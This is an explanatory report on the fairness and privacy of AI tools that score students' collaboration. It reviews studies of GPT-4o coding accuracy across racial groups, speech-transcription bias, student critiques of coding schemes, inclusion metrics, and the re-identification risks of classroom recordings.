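| Group | Participants | Messages | Two human raters | Expert and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 298 | 6,002 | 0.653 | 0.678 |
| Black | 35 | 662 | 0.652 | 0.613 |
| Hispanic | 36 | 657 | 0.667 | 0.685 |
| Asian | 32 | 674 | 0.746 | 0.664 |

In the mixed-effects model, no group differed significantly from White participants overall. The negotiation task, which GPT-4o found hardest to code, was less reassuring:

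| Group | Messages | Two human raters | Expert and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,795 | 0.488 | 0.605 |
| Black | 253 | 0.466 | 0.435 |
| Hispanic | 106 | 0.405 | 0.572 |
| Asian | 176 | 0.634 | 0.476 |

The gap between Black and White participants did not appear in the other tasks. GPT-4o's kappas were almost the same for both groups in the letter-to-number task (0.720 and 0.726) and higher for Black participants in the decision-making task (0.768 versus 0.687).

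### Is the gap in the negotiation task a problem?

Hao and colleagues think the gap comes from unusually high agreement between GPT-4o and the expert for White participants, rather than from bias against Black participants. The two human raters agreed with each other about equally well for both groups, and GPT-4o's agreement with the expert for Black participants was close to that human level (0.435 against 0.466). For White participants, GPT-4o agreed with the expert much more closely than the second human did. The researchers suggest that White participants' style may be closer to the text on which OpenAI trained the model, that their messages may have been less ambiguous, or that the difference is due to chance.

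The appendix gives some reason to doubt that the whole gap comes from White participants' messages. Its coefficients imply that, in the negotiation task, the second human agreed with the expert on about 69 per cent of a typical Black participant's messages, while GPT-4o did so on about 62 per cent. For a typical White participant, the figures are 64 per cent for the second human and 71 per cent for GPT-4o. Kappa shows a smaller shortfall for GPT-4o on Black participants' messages because it adjusts for the agreement expected by chance.

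Even if the explanation is right, the unequal accuracy would still be a problem for a school. The kappas for White and Black participants differ by about 0.02 with two human raters and by 0.17 when GPT-4o replaces the second human. If two people each sent 20 negotiating messages, then at the rates above, about 14 of the first person's messages and 12 of the second's would get the expert's label. A score built from those labels would be more accurate for the first person.

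The second person's score could be lower or higher, depending on which wrong labels the model assigns. If GPT-4o labels an offer of compromise as "sharing information", the student loses credit for negotiating, and the opposite mistake would add credit. Hao and colleagues didn't compare the groups within each category because some categories would have had too few messages.

In grading, an error that falls mostly on one group affects how its members rank against their classmates, even if the model's labels are about as good as a second human's for Black participants and better for White participants. The best defence of the model is that it helps some people and does little harm to others, which would be reasonable if the labels were used only for private feedback.

 

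For Asian participants, GPT-4o also agreed with the expert less than the second human did, both in the negotiation task and overall. Hao and colleagues attribute the negotiation result to limited statistical power. That is a weak explanation, because low power makes real differences harder to detect, and this difference was statistically significant. A better reason for caution is that the researchers compared human and GPT-4o agreement for four groups in each of three tasks, and one false positive in 12 comparisons would not be surprising.

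The samples are also small. A typical participant typed about 15 messages per task, so the 253 negotiation messages from Black participants probably came from 16 or 17 people, and the 106 from Hispanic participants may have come from seven. A few people with unusual writing styles could create a gap of this size or hide a real one.

Hao and colleagues acknowledge that equal agreement on single messages doesn't guarantee fair scores, because disparities could still emerge when a platform adds the labels together. Random mistakes partly cancel out over a term's messages, but mistakes in the same direction add up. The researchers therefore call consistent coding necessary for fairness, and they recommend using such models alongside human coders rather than in place of them.

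Like the team's earlier study, this one tested paid adults typing online instead of students talking in class. It did not compare native speakers with people still learning English, or disabled participants with others. The model was a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the results don't show whether newer models' errors are spread more evenly across groups. The test also treats the expert's label as correct, although students may disagree with how raters interpret their words. *When Youth Enter The Chat* (2026) argues that transcripts alone miss why students change how they speak with different audiences.

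### Can a model tell who wrote a text?

GPT-4o could have treated the ETS groups differently only if their messages contained clues about who wrote them. Evidence from outside group work suggests that writing often contains such clues. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o 5,592 argumentative essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. In separate sessions, they asked it to guess the writer's gender, guess whether the writer was a native English speaker, and score the essay from 1 to 6.

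GPT-4o gave a definite answer about the writer's gender for only about 8 per cent of essays, but on average 92 per cent of those answers were right. It guessed the writer's first language for 99 per cent of essays, with an average accuracy of 82 per cent.

The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because about 90 per cent of the writers were native speakers. Always answering "native" would have been more accurate than GPT-4o on five of the six essay topics. On the first topic, GPT-4o must have mislabelled at least 89 native speakers as non-native, although only 26 of the 875 writers were non-native. On the sixth topic, where a quarter of the writers were non-native, GPT-4o was right 86 per cent of the time, against 75 per cent for always answering "native". That topic also had two-thirds of all the non-native writers, so it provides most of the evidence that GPT-4o can recognise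 them.

GPT-4o's scores agreed moderately with those of human raters. When it had correctly guessed a writer's first language, its scoring errors were larger for non-native writers than for native ones, by about 0.2 points on the six-point scale. The difference almost disappeared when it had guessed wrongly or declined to guess. There was no comparable pattern for gender.

These results do not establish that GPT-4o recognises non-native writers and then marks them unfairly. It guessed the writer's background and scored the essay in separate sessions, so the guess could not have influenced the score directly. Recognisably non-native essays may contain more unusual phrasing, which could make them harder to score even for a model without information about the writer's background. The pattern also varied by topic and reversed on the second. Larger errors do not necessarily mean lower scores,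 since an error can favour the student.

Whichever explanation is right, a school that deletes names from its transcripts of group work still keeps the wording, which is associated with the larger errors. A single chat message holds fewer clues than an essay, but a term of recorded discussion would hold many more.

A platform can at least avoid telling the model a student's race. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) reports a small demonstration in which a GPT model scored the same third-grade essay twice, using prompts that differed by one word, and gave the higher score when the prompt described the student as White. One essay proves little, but there is no good reason to include the label. The paper also cites Hardy, who found racial bias in language models' ratings of classroom teaching even when the models didn't know the teacher's race, so withholding the label would not prevent that bias.

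More data may help when researchers train a model on examples. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*, studied the scoring of middle-school students' written science answers. They found no bias against English learners when the training data included roughly 1,000 or 30,000 of them, but saw possible problems at around 200. A prompted model like the one at ETS is given only a few dozen examples. Yang and colleagues suggest choosing those examples from students of different backgrounds, but did not test this.

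### Labels that start from speech

No published audit appears to compare how well models that rate students' collaboration from audio or video work across demographic groups. Small samples are one obstacle. For example, the block-weighing recordings that Venkatesha and colleagues used cover only ten groups of three people.

The nearest equivalent study is about tutors. *It feels like we're not meeting the criteria* (Ezema, Chandler and colleagues, 2025) audits software that gives feedback on tutoring in low-income American schools. Each tutor works online with two to five ninth-grade mathematics students. Whisper transcribes the tutor's speech, and a classifier labels six "talk moves", such as pressing a student for reasoning or asking one student to respond to another's idea. The tutors' coaches then see how often each move occurred.

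The researchers compared 18 Black and 16 white tutors, matching their utterances on length, background noise, and the speaker's age and pronouns. Whisper's word error rate was 0.48 for the Black tutors and 0.39 for the white ones. Expert coders then labelled the talk moves in a subset of these recordings, which allowed the researchers to follow the errors through to the feedback:

| | White tutors | Black tutors |
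|---|---|---|
| Utterances with a talk move, according to experts | 23.3% | 27.1% |
| According to the classifier, from human transcripts | 22.2% | 25.5% |
| According to the classifier, from Whisper transcripts | 19.8% | 20.2% |
| Classifier's F1 score, human transcripts | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Classifier's F1 score, Whisper transcripts | 0.54 | 0.51 |

With human transcripts, the classifier worked about equally well for both groups of tutors. With Whisper transcripts, the odds of a wrong label were 50 per cent higher for Black tutors. The experts had found more talk moves in the Black tutors' speech, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. That difference disappeared in the automatic feedback, so a coach would have seen the two groups performing equally.

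Ezema and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to retrain Whisper on about 8,000 utterances from each group. On the recordings with expert labels, this cut the word error rate from 0.44 to 0.35 for Black tutors and from 0.32 to 0.28 for white tutors. The classifier's F1 score rose to 0.58 for Black tutors and stayed at 0.54 for white tutors. The gap in F1 had reversed, but the odds of a wrong label were still 39 per cent higher for Black tutors (a difference on the edge of statistical significance), so a vendor could truthfully report either result.

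The second remedy was to train the classifier on Whisper's faulty transcripts as well as the human ones, so that it would learn to handle the errors. The F1 score rose by only 0.01 for Black tutors and fell by 0.03 for white tutors, so the gap narrowed mostly because results for white tutors got worse.

These speakers were adults recorded online, each with their own microphone, and the classifier is an older type of language model. The researchers could not run the same comparison on the students because they had no data on the students' backgrounds.

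### Estimating attention from faces and watches

Other systems estimate how attentive a student looks instead of analyzing what they say. *Fairness-Aware Multimodal Transformer Modeling for Real-Time Student Attention Estimation* (Fragkiadakis, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) describes an attempt to build a fair one. It used recordings of 57 students in nine kinds of lesson, from lectures to robotics work. Cameras filmed the students' faces, smartwatches recorded their heart rate and movement, and experts rated each student's attention every second on a scale from 1 to 5. The model estimates the rating from the previous ten seconds of recordings.

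The researchers could not test for racial bias. The dataset's creators had used software to infer each student's gender, age and ethnicity, and it classified about 95 per cent of the students as white. The researchers could test only for gender and age bias, and the software's labels for those may be wrong.

The model learned little. Most ratings fell between 2 and 3, so always guessing the average rating would give an average error of 0.312 points. The best model, which combined camera and watch data, had an average error of 0.283, and watch data alone did no better than guessing the average. The gap in error between men and women was small, at 0.015 points, but the gap between the age groups with the lowest and highest error was 0.126, about four times the best model's improvement over guessing the average.

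To reduce these gaps, the researchers changed what the model minimises during training:

training loss = prediction error + λ × (error for the worst-served group − error for the best-served group)

The number λ sets how much the gap counts. At zero the model cares only about accuracy, and larger values make it give up some accuracy for a smaller gap. The researchers chose λ by testing on nine students whom they had kept out of training (the validation group), then measured the result on nine others whom the model had never seen:

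| Gap in error between groups | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, validation students | 0.020 | 0.005 |
| Gender, unseen students | 0.015 | 0.022 |
| Age, validation students | 0.105 | 0.093 |
| Age, unseen students | 0.126 | 0.150 |

The penalty worked on the students used to tune it but failed on new ones. When the researchers repeated the experiment with ten different divisions of the students, the age gap shrank in nine of the ten validation groups but in only two of the ten unseen groups. This is probably because the samples were tiny. The original unseen group had three men and one person in the oldest age group, so the gap largely reflected how well the model suited a few individuals.

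A school that buys an attention monitor with a fairness certificate should ask whether the vendor measured fairness on students whose data was not used to build or tune the system. Larger samples would make the statistics more reliable, but the model would still learn to reproduce experts' opinions about who looks attentive. A student who listens best while staring at the desk may get a low rating from both the experts and the model.

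### Detecting boredom and confusion from clicks

Emotion detectors raise similar questions. The EU's AI Act largely bans emotion recognition in schools when it relies on faces, voices or other biometric data. Some detectors instead use only a student's clicks. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in Affect Detectors with Constructed Categories of Student Identity* (Nasiar, Belitz and colleagues, 2025) audits four of these, for boredom, confusion, concentration and frustration, in MATHia. Middle-school students use this program to practise mathematics individually, so this evidence also comes from outside group work.

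Trained observers watched students in class and noted their apparent emotional state. The researchers then built detectors that predict those notes from the program's logs, such as errors, attempts and requests for hints. To find out which identities mattered to the students, the researchers asked them to complete the sentence "I am..." up to 20 times rather than tick boxes for race and gender. The analysis covered 95 students who had both kinds of data.

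The researchers measured performance mainly by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen moment of, for example, confusion above a randomly chosen moment without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. No detector was strong overall, with scores between 0.65 and 0.74. The confusion detector scored 0.72 for boys and 0.62 for girls. It scored 0.55 for students who identified with a particular West African nationality and 0.66 for students who gave another race or nationality. A teacher who used it to find confused students in the West African group would be close to guessing.

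These gaps are possible problems rather than established ones, and Nasiar and colleagues present them that way. They looked for differences of at least 0.1 in a table of 112 comparisons, without testing whether chance could explain them. The observers recorded only 109 moments of confusion among 163 students, so the 18 West African students may have had about a dozen between them. It is also unclear how many students from each group were in the final analysis, because the published group sizes add up to 183, not 95.

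The researchers found more performance gaps for the identities that students had described in their own words than for race and gender. The boredom detector, for example, scored 0.56 for students who described themselves positively as learners, such as "good at math", and 0.72 for those who said nothing on the subject. School records don't include these self-descriptions, so an audit based on official categories would have missed this gap. The researchers did not test any way of reducing the gaps.

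## Does the definition of good collaboration favour some students?

Accuracy tests can show whether an automated coder could replace a human rater, but they don't test the coding scheme itself. Suppose a school gives students one point for every remark that shares information or builds on a teammate's idea. In one lesson, a student makes 20 such remarks. Another makes two and spends the rest of the time solving the problem on paper, and the group copies the solution. The software labels every remark exactly as an expert would, and the students score 20 and 2. If the second way of taking part is more common among, say, students who are still learning English, they will score lower on average, and comparing the software's labels with an expert's will not reveal the problem.

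*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) divides a gap between two groups' results into four parts:

gap = structural disadvantage + bias from the outcome measure + bias from the inputs + bias from the training procedure

The outcome measure, here the experts' labels, stands in for what a school cares about. The inputs are the data the model receives, such as a transcript without gestures. The training procedure adds bias if the model learns imperfectly from its examples. Structural disadvantage covers the rest, such as the effect of worse teaching in earlier years.

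Suppose two groups of students collaborate equally well, so that the first term is zero. Experts watch the videos, apply a scheme that rewards frequent talk, and rate the first group 8 points higher. The best possible score based on transcripts alone would widen the gap to 10 points, and the trained model widens it to 11. An audit that compares the model with these experts could find at most 3 of the 11 points. If the experts had rated transcripts instead of videos, the audit could find only 1 point.

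### Four students check their own labels

For *When Youth Enter The Chat*, Liliana Santos-Deonizio and three colleagues at Stanford University showed students how a language model had labelled their own talk. They started with a conventional test of the model's accuracy. They recorded middle-school maths groups in two large urban districts on the West Coast of the United States. Each group included at least one student who spoke Spanish at home. People corrected the automatic transcripts, and six current and former educators labelled 41,196 single-sentence utterances using 16 codes drawn from research on collaboration and maths learning. An utterance could have several codes.

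The researchers compared three models and chose GPT-5.1. Its prompt contained a definition of each code, three examples and three non-examples. These are the results for the seven codes that were most common in the later case study:

| Code | What it covers | First F1 | Final F1 | Final precision | Final recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Asking a question | 0.717 | 0.947 | 0.955 | 0.938 |
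| Off-task | Talk unrelated to the task or how to approach it | 0.764 | 0.817 | 0.734 | 0.921 |
| Claim | A mathematical statement or conjecture | 0.653 | 0.757 | 0.894 | 0.656 |
| Understanding | Whether someone understands the maths | 0.639 | 0.700 | 0.605 | 0.830 |
| Recording | Talk about the microphones or researchers | 0.661 | 0.682 | 0.564 | 0.863 |
| Next step | Suggesting what to do next | 0.586 | 0.631 | 0.515 | 0.815 |
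| Disagree | Disputing a classmate's reasoning | 0.429 | 0.473 | 0.481 | 0.464 |

Between the first and final scores, the researchers rewrote some definitions and corrected inconsistencies in the human labels. The largest gain was for questions and came from correcting those labels. The researchers retested GPT-5.1 on the same transcripts in which they had found the problems, so its final scores are probably a little too high. Even so, the experts judged about 27 of every 100 remarks that it labelled off-task to be on-task, and it missed more than half of the disagreements. The experts also had difficulty, because they sometimes needed to hear a student's intonation or see what the student was pointing at.

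The next school year, Santos-Deonizio observed seven lessons of one 8th-grade maths class at a school that mainly serves Latino and African American families. She chose four students who often worked in the same pairs. Ximena, a Latina student whom the school classes as an English learner, worked with Destiny, who is Latina and Haitian. Diego, who is Latino, worked with Drake, who is African American. Santos-Deonizio and the students went through excerpts of the pairs' conversations. She asked what they had been thinking, and then showed them GPT-5.1's labels.

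The students agreed with most of the labels and objected mainly to "off-task" and "claim". GPT-5.1 labelled Ximena off-task when she said "Math pisses me off" while working through a division problem with Destiny. "Technically I wasn't really off task," Ximena said, because she had been talking about maths, "but not in a good way". She made the same objection about telling Destiny, who wanted her to check an answer, that she was asking the wrong person, and about joking to the teacher that she was smart enough for high school.

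I don't expect every teacher to accept all three objections, since the joke is only loosely about the task. But a teacher could learn from the first remark that a student was getting frustrated while doing the work, and an off-task label hides that.

Diego objected to the scheme itself. GPT-5.1 had labelled his remark to Drake, "I feel like it's twenty-eight for some reason," as both a claim and a disagreement. Diego said he was only guessing and hadn't ruled out other answers. He asked, "There's no guess?" The scheme had no label for guesses, and its definition of a claim includes conjectures. GPT-5.1 had therefore followed its instructions in labelling the remark a claim, and an accuracy test would count that label as correct.

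GPT-5.1 labelled counting aloud as a claim, both when Diego said "Sixty. Seventy." and when Ximena counted up to forty in tens. Diego pointed out that a claim means saying what the answer is. Santos-Deonizio and colleagues think that the scheme already makes this distinction and that the model failed to apply it. Checking the model's labels against expert labels could catch that kind of mistake, but not a missing category.

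Adding a "guess" category is easy once someone has asked Diego. Asking is harder, because a developer looking at the table would see no reason to do it. A student's account also isn't enough to decide the label. The interviews took place after the lessons, students have an obvious reason to reject "off-task", and a joke that seemed harmless to the speaker may have distracted a teammate. Students' answers are best treated as a second opinion, based partly on things the raters don't know.

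Four students from one class can't show how often such disputes arise, or whether multilingual students have more of them than their classmates. The four also commented on a finished scheme, and the researchers expect that students would find more problems if they helped write one.

### Why talk time misleads

Carlos, a Latino boy in the same class, rarely spoke in his group but worked steadily on his own. Drake talked readily, both in his group and to the whole class. A count of academic talk would score Drake much higher than Carlos, although the difference may reflect how they prefer to work. Most of the class was quiet. Even when the teacher asked pairs to talk, many students kept their heads down and went on writing equations.

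Some of this silence came from the classroom's layout and schedule rather than the students' personalities. Two students, Malik and Luna, sat on either side of a gap between two tables, where it was hard to hear, and they worked separately. The teacher usually allowed one or two minutes for partner talk, and parts of the curriculum had students working alone on computers. On a participation chart, silence with these causes would look like a trait of the student.

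Destiny said she had social anxiety and found it much easier to sit beside someone she knew, so her share of the talk could fall after a change in the seating plan. Other disabilities may have similar effects. A student who stammers, follows the discussion through an interpreter or types into a speech device will probably take fewer or shorter turns, however much they contribute to the group's thinking.

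Language also affects how much of a student's ability appears in the transcript. The school neither banned Spanish nor encouraged it in lessons. Ximena interpreted for Spanish-speaking classmates in physical education but said she didn't use Spanish in maths.

Cultural background can matter even when everyone speaks the same language. Moffat, Fowler and Matz (2024), in *Formative Assessment of Equity and Inclusion in Student Teams*, describe research on teams of engineering students at the University of Michigan. Part of it involved coding how team members presented themselves, from "expert" for firm statements to "novice" for helplessness or confusion. Their example of a novice remark is "Yeah I've never actually lived with snow", from a discussion that involved shovelling. The speaker may have been confused, or may have been telling the team something useful about who would struggle with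 the design. On a different task, someone else would have been labelled a novice. The codes also rank "Safety should probably be first" below a blunt assertion because of the word "probably". That is reasonable for describing how students present themselves, but a grade based on it would reward bluntness.

Assigned roles also distort the count, a problem nursing students at Monash complained about in their own charts. Equal talk doesn't guarantee equal standing, since a student who takes notes and announces the time may speak as often as the one who makes every decision. Moffat and colleagues call equality of talking time a "rough proxy" for equity and cite earlier work in which apparently equal status masked inequity.

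### The same skill, measured differently

The problem can also arise from a model's features, which are the quantities it uses to make its estimate, such as the number of words in a turn. Education researchers call a feature differentially expressive when it reflects the same skill differently in different groups. *Differential Expressiveness* (Shen, 2024) explores a related idea for algorithmic bias in general.

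Suppose that in one group of students, good reasoners average 20 words a turn and weak ones 8. A cut-off of 14 words separates them fairly well. In a second group, whose members are still learning English, good reasoners average 12 words and weak ones 5. Word count is informative in both groups, but the 14-word cut-off would class most of the second group's good reasoners as weak. A lower cut-off for that group would solve the problem, but the software would then need data on which students are still learning English.

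An equal-accuracy test can catch this if the experts recognise good reasoning in short turns, because the model will miss more of it in the second group. If the experts also tend to equate length with reasoning, the model's output will match their judgements and it will pass the test.

Length matters in real group work. Barron, Ganesh and colleagues, in *What Do LIWC Features Capture in Multilingual Classroom Talk?*, examined 204 utterances from small-group science lessons in three Midwestern school districts. LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count) is widely used software that counts words in categories such as emotion and social relationships. Two bilingual annotators marked whether each utterance conveyed content, managed relations between speakers, or both. Among LIWC's summary measures, word count and words per sentence had the strongest correlations with content, at 0.28 each. These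 correlations are weak, but they favour students who talk at length. When a classmate asked whether there were many sea urchins or few, one boy answered "Muchos" ("many"), which the annotators recognised as content.

LIWC also works with one language's dictionary at a time. Another student in the study said "Matando a las … um … urchins" ("Killing the … um … urchins"). To analyse that sentence, a researcher has to leave part of it out, translate it, or accept that the dictionary won't recognise some of the words. The study was small and the researchers selected passages in which students mixed languages, so it doesn't show how much such errors would change students' scores.

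Evidence from individual work shows that averages can hide bias. *Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing for Math Learners of Different Reading Ability* tested a common method of estimating, from a student's answers, whether they have mastered a skill. The method was equally accurate on average for weaker and stronger readers but showed bias on specific skills. Weaker readers also had a lower rate of mastery on first answers (0.687 against 0.776). A student may get a wordy maths problem wrong because of trouble with the reading, and a student who says little about a written task in a group could be quiet for the same reason.

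More data from the affected students may not be enough. *Investigation of behavioral Differences*, which also concerns individual learning software, found that bias came mainly from a lack of certain behaviours in the data, although behaviour and demographic group were closely connected. If that holds for group work, adding more English learners to the training data would help most when some of them take part in ways that are rare in the existing data.

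### Can the same tools expose exclusion?

Software that counts talk can also show a teacher that a group is ignoring someone. *Measuring Inclusion in Interaction* (Choi and Nixon, 2026) proposes "inclusion analytics", which measures who gets to speak, whether the social climate is respectful, and whose ideas the group takes up.

For access to the floor, they line up the speakers from quietest to most talkative and add up their shares of the talk. They then compare these running totals with what the totals would be if everyone spoke equally:

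inequality = 2 × (sum of the differences) / (number of speakers − 1)

If three people take 5, 35 and 40 turns, the running totals are 6, 50 and 100 per cent. Equal speakers would give 33, 67 and 100. The differences add up to about 0.44, so the inequality is 2 × 0.44 / 2 = 0.44. Zero means perfect equality, and 1 means that one person did all the talking. (The formula printed in the paper lacks the factor of 2, but without it the maximum would be 0.5, and the reported results would not fit.)

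The software measures the social climate by searching each message for 11 kinds of polite wording, such as thanks, apologies and hedges. It then calculates how closely the pattern of counts matches the patterns in any of the next four messages that other people wrote. A speaker whose politeness nobody returns gets a low score. A message with no polite wording gets no score.

There are two measures of whether the group takes up an idea. The first converts messages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and calculates how similar a message is to other people's messages among the next four. It then subtracts the message's average similarity to randomly chosen messages from elsewhere in the conversation, because messages about the same task tend to be similar. The second scores approval, such as "good idea", in the next three turns. Approval counts for 1 in the first turn, 0.7 in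 the second and 0.49 in the third, so approval in the first and third turns gives 1.49.

Choi and Nixon first tried these measures on conversations in which GPT-5.2 played three undergraduates solving a survival puzzle. In some conversations, they told the model to make the third speaker quiet, rude or ignored. The talk measure, inequality in turns, averaged 0.09 in 50 balanced teams and 0.45 in 50 unbalanced ones, and every unbalanced team scored higher than every balanced one. This was an easy test, because the third speaker had only about five turns.

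The politeness measure was harder to interpret. When the third speaker was rude, the scores of the two polite speakers fell from about 0.35 to 0.2, while the rude speaker had no score. A teacher who took the scores as a measure of each student's manners would blame the polite speakers. The word list is also crude. It counts every "can" and "will" as polite, so it would count "you can shut up" but miss courtesy expressed in Spanish or through tone of voice.

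Neither measure of idea uptake identified the ignored speaker. Teammates often repeated an idea to dismiss it, which made their messages similar to the original, and they said "yeah" so often that everyone seemed to have support.

Choi and Nixon then analysed real text chats from 37 teams of three people and 37 teams of two people and a GPT-4o teammate:

| Measure | Three people | Two people and an AI |
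|---|---|---|
| Inequality, counting turns | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Inequality, counting words | 0.39 | 0.64 |

Teams with an AI looked slightly more equal when measured by turns, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance, and much less equal when measured by words. The AI took a similar number of turns but wrote far longer messages. Any school that uses a balance score must also choose between turns and words, and that choice may determine which students appear dominant.

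People's ideas scored higher than the AI's on both measures of uptake. Choi and Nixon suggest that people often accepted the AI's ideas without discussing them. If so, an idea can score low because a group adopted it without comment. The simulations also show that a group can dismiss an idea and still give it a normal score. Because the comparison was between people and an AI, it can't show whether the measures detect the exclusion of minoritized learners.

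Moffat and colleagues had a more encouraging result with transcripts of three engineering teams. A measure of how much teammates took up a person's contributions was among those that best matched the researchers' own impression of each team. But three teams is a very small sample, and one member spoke so little that it skewed their team's scores.

Wise and Li (2024), in *Exploring Strength- and Growth-Based Learning Analytics*, suggest using uptake measures to find ideas that nobody took up. A teacher could then return to those ideas. Wise and Li haven't built such a tool, and the results above suggest that current measures would miss many of these ideas. The approach has the advantage of directing attention to how the group listened. If a platform instead added the uptake score to a student's grade, it would penalise the student for being ignored.

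### Equal accuracy or equity?

A model passes a narrow test of fairness if it agrees with experts equally well for every group. The main argument for this test is that a vendor can fail it, because a school can specify the groups, the sample and the largest acceptable gap, and someone else can repeat the measurement. *Toward Reliable Estimation of Algorithmic Bias for Minority Groups* (Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi, 2026) describes accurate estimation as the first step in auditing and reducing group bias. The test also leaves the definition of good collaboration to teachers, whom parents and students can challenge.

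Another argument for keeping the test narrow is that a gap in participation scores may reflect a real difference in participation. Students who speak less have fewer chances to put their reasoning into words, which Choi and Nixon regard as a loss for their learning. If a school adjusted its scheme until every group had the same average, it could hide that some students' teammates were shutting them out.

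Uttamchandani and Quick (2022), in *An Introduction to Fairness, Absence of Bias, and Equity in Learning Analytics*, argue that algorithms should at least be fair and unbiased, but that even a less biased tool always supports some ways of taking part over others. They want developers to ask whether a tool reinforces or challenges the disadvantages that students already face, and to involve students in judging it. *Representation Fidelity* (2026) similarly argues that nobody can properly justify any automated decision if the data leave out what the people concerned consider relevant.

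The wider test is most persuasive when the standard itself is wrong. A teacher who undervalues quiet students may still notice Carlos's worksheet and change their mind. Software that copies the same standard perfectly will mark him down in every lesson, and its equal accuracy will make the result look fair.

It is difficult to decide when a tool has passed the wider test. Moffat and colleagues reviewed 42 publications on equity in teams and identified seven facets, including participation, power, ownership and the freedom to take risks. It is hard to see how a school could set a threshold for all seven. Ximena, her teacher and an expert rater may also disagree about what counts as off-task, and the test includes no rule for deciding whose view should prevail.

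Ratings from classmates aren't a neutral alternative. In ratings by more than 5,000 college students, Moffat and colleagues found that female, white and American students tended to get higher scores from their teammates. The ratings were collected before and after the form was changed so that students rated everyone on one question before moving to the next. White and Asian students rated minoritized teammates higher after the change, but the disadvantage for international students seemed to get worse.

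A school can use both tests if it starts with the scheme. Adding a category for guesses changes which labels count as correct, so earlier accuracy results no longer apply. How much evidence the school needs depends on how it uses the scores. If they count towards a grade that puts Carlos below Drake, the school needs evidence beyond the software's agreement with its raters, starting with what Carlos wrote on the worksheet.

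## What can recordings of group work reveal, and how are they reused?

When a system records group work to score how students collaborate, the microphone picks up their reasoning along with their accents, coughs and remarks about people's families. The recording can be kept after the lesson, so other people may use it for other purposes.

### What each kind of data exposes

A voice can identify its owner, which is how MobileGroupVis tells speakers apart. Voices also hold clues to other traits, and Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HearSay Benchmark*, tested how well 13 audio language models could pick them up. They gave the models more than 22,000 clips, mostly from public lectures, and asked about eight traits of the speakers. These are the results for five of the traits, as percentages of correct answers:

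| Trait | Average of nine open-source models | Best of all 13 models |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 93 | 96 |
| Health | 43 | 50 |
| Age | 31 | 50 |
| Accent | 26 | 54 |
| Income | 26 | 61 |

The models were usually right about gender and unreliable about everything else, though a few did far better than average on accent and income. Refusals counted as wrong answers, so the low scores partly reflect models that declined to guess. Given only transcripts, even the best models did worse than random guessing on most traits, which suggests that the models relied on the sound of the voice. The speakers were mostly adults lecturing in public, so the scores don't reliably show what a model could infer about a 12-year-old. A wrong guess can also harm a student if it ends up in their file as a fact about their health.

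A developer can sometimes infer a speaker's mood or speech disorder even when the audio never leaves the school. In federated training, a model learns from recordings where they are stored, and the developer receives only the changes to the model. *Personal Attribute Leakage in Federated Speech Models* (2025) describes an attempt to guess speakers' traits from those changes. Each guess was between two options, so chance would give 50 per cent. Guesses about age group were right 94 to 100 per cent of the time, and guesses about accent 80 to 100 per cent. With Whisper, the attack distinguished calm from angry speech 83 per cent of the time and also detected dysarthria, a disorder that slurs speech. With an older recogniser, it did no better than chance on emotion. The samples were small.

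Video also shows faces, clothing, hearing aids and who fell asleep, and in an online meeting it may show a student's bedroom. A face can be enough to identify someone. An opinion article in Times Higher Education describes how two Harvard students combined smart glasses with face recognition to identify people and find their personal information almost instantly.

Position data from one exercise in the Monash ward seems fairly harmless, because it mostly shows who looked after which patient. If a school kept such logs for a term, they would also show who always stands together and who moves away when a certain classmate arrives. Charts of who spoke to whom, like the Monash one, would also add up to a map of friendships over a term. Nobody seems to have measured how accurate such a map would be, but even a rough one would give adults information that students normally keep among themselves.

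Recordings of group work can reveal private details about people who were not present. In transcripts of maths tutoring, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Redact or Keep?*, found that references to family were among the most common private details, alongside the names of students and tutors. A student who says "My brother failed this class", for example, reveals information about the brother. Researchers who interview pupils can limit such disclosures by avoiding questions that are likely to draw out highly personal answers, as *The Quick Red Fox gets the best Data Driven Classroom Interviews* (2025), a manual for such interviews, advises. They cannot do this in group work, where students choose the questions.

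### One student's file contains the others

Most privacy rules are designed for records about one person, but much of the data from group work describes what happened between people.

Suppose a chart shows that four students did 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the talking, and the fourth student asks the school to delete her data. If the school deletes only her figure, anyone can recover it by subtracting the other three from 100. If the school also rescales the remaining shares to total 100, they become about 44, 33 and 22, which overstates how much of the conversation each of the other students contributed.

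The transcript has the same problem. Deleting her turns leaves her teammates' replies, and a reply such as "but your mum's a nurse, you should know" gives away what she said and something about her mother. Many of the labels depend on other people too. "Disagree" needs somebody to disagree with, and a score for how far the group took up a student's ideas is a record of the teammates' behaviour. A school that shows one parent the full transcript also shows that parent what three other families' children said. (Whether one student can agree to this on behalf of the table is a question about consent, which has its own difficulties.)

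### Why removing names falls short

The role colours on the Monash charts hide a nursing student's name from strangers, but everyone at the debrief knew who had played the red nurse. *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective* (2026) reports that software could infer gender from a speaker's recordings with 99 per cent accuracy, and age and accent less reliably. About a third of the speakers in its dataset had a combination of inferred traits that nobody else shared. In a group of four, almost any detail can identify a student, such as being the only girl.

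Transcribing the speech and destroying the audio removes the voice but keeps the speaker's habits of wording. Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, tested how well language models could tell from text alone whether two podcast transcripts came from the same speaker. Each test used about 200 words from one transcript and 20 utterances from another. The study reported the equal error rate, which is a model's error rate when it is set to wrongly match different speakers as often as it fails to match the same speaker. Random guessing gives 0.5. The two best models scored between 0.25 and 0.29 when the transcripts came from different episodes.

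Suppose someone has an unnamed transcript and samples of talk from all 30 students in a class. At an error rate of 0.26, the model would match the transcript to the right student about three times in four, but it would also match it to about seven or eight of the other 29. The words alone would usually narrow the class to eight or nine students, and someone who also knew the group or the seating plan could often identify the speaker. The strongest models lost the most accuracy when the researchers gave them only 50 words, so quiet students may be harder to trace this way than talkative ones.

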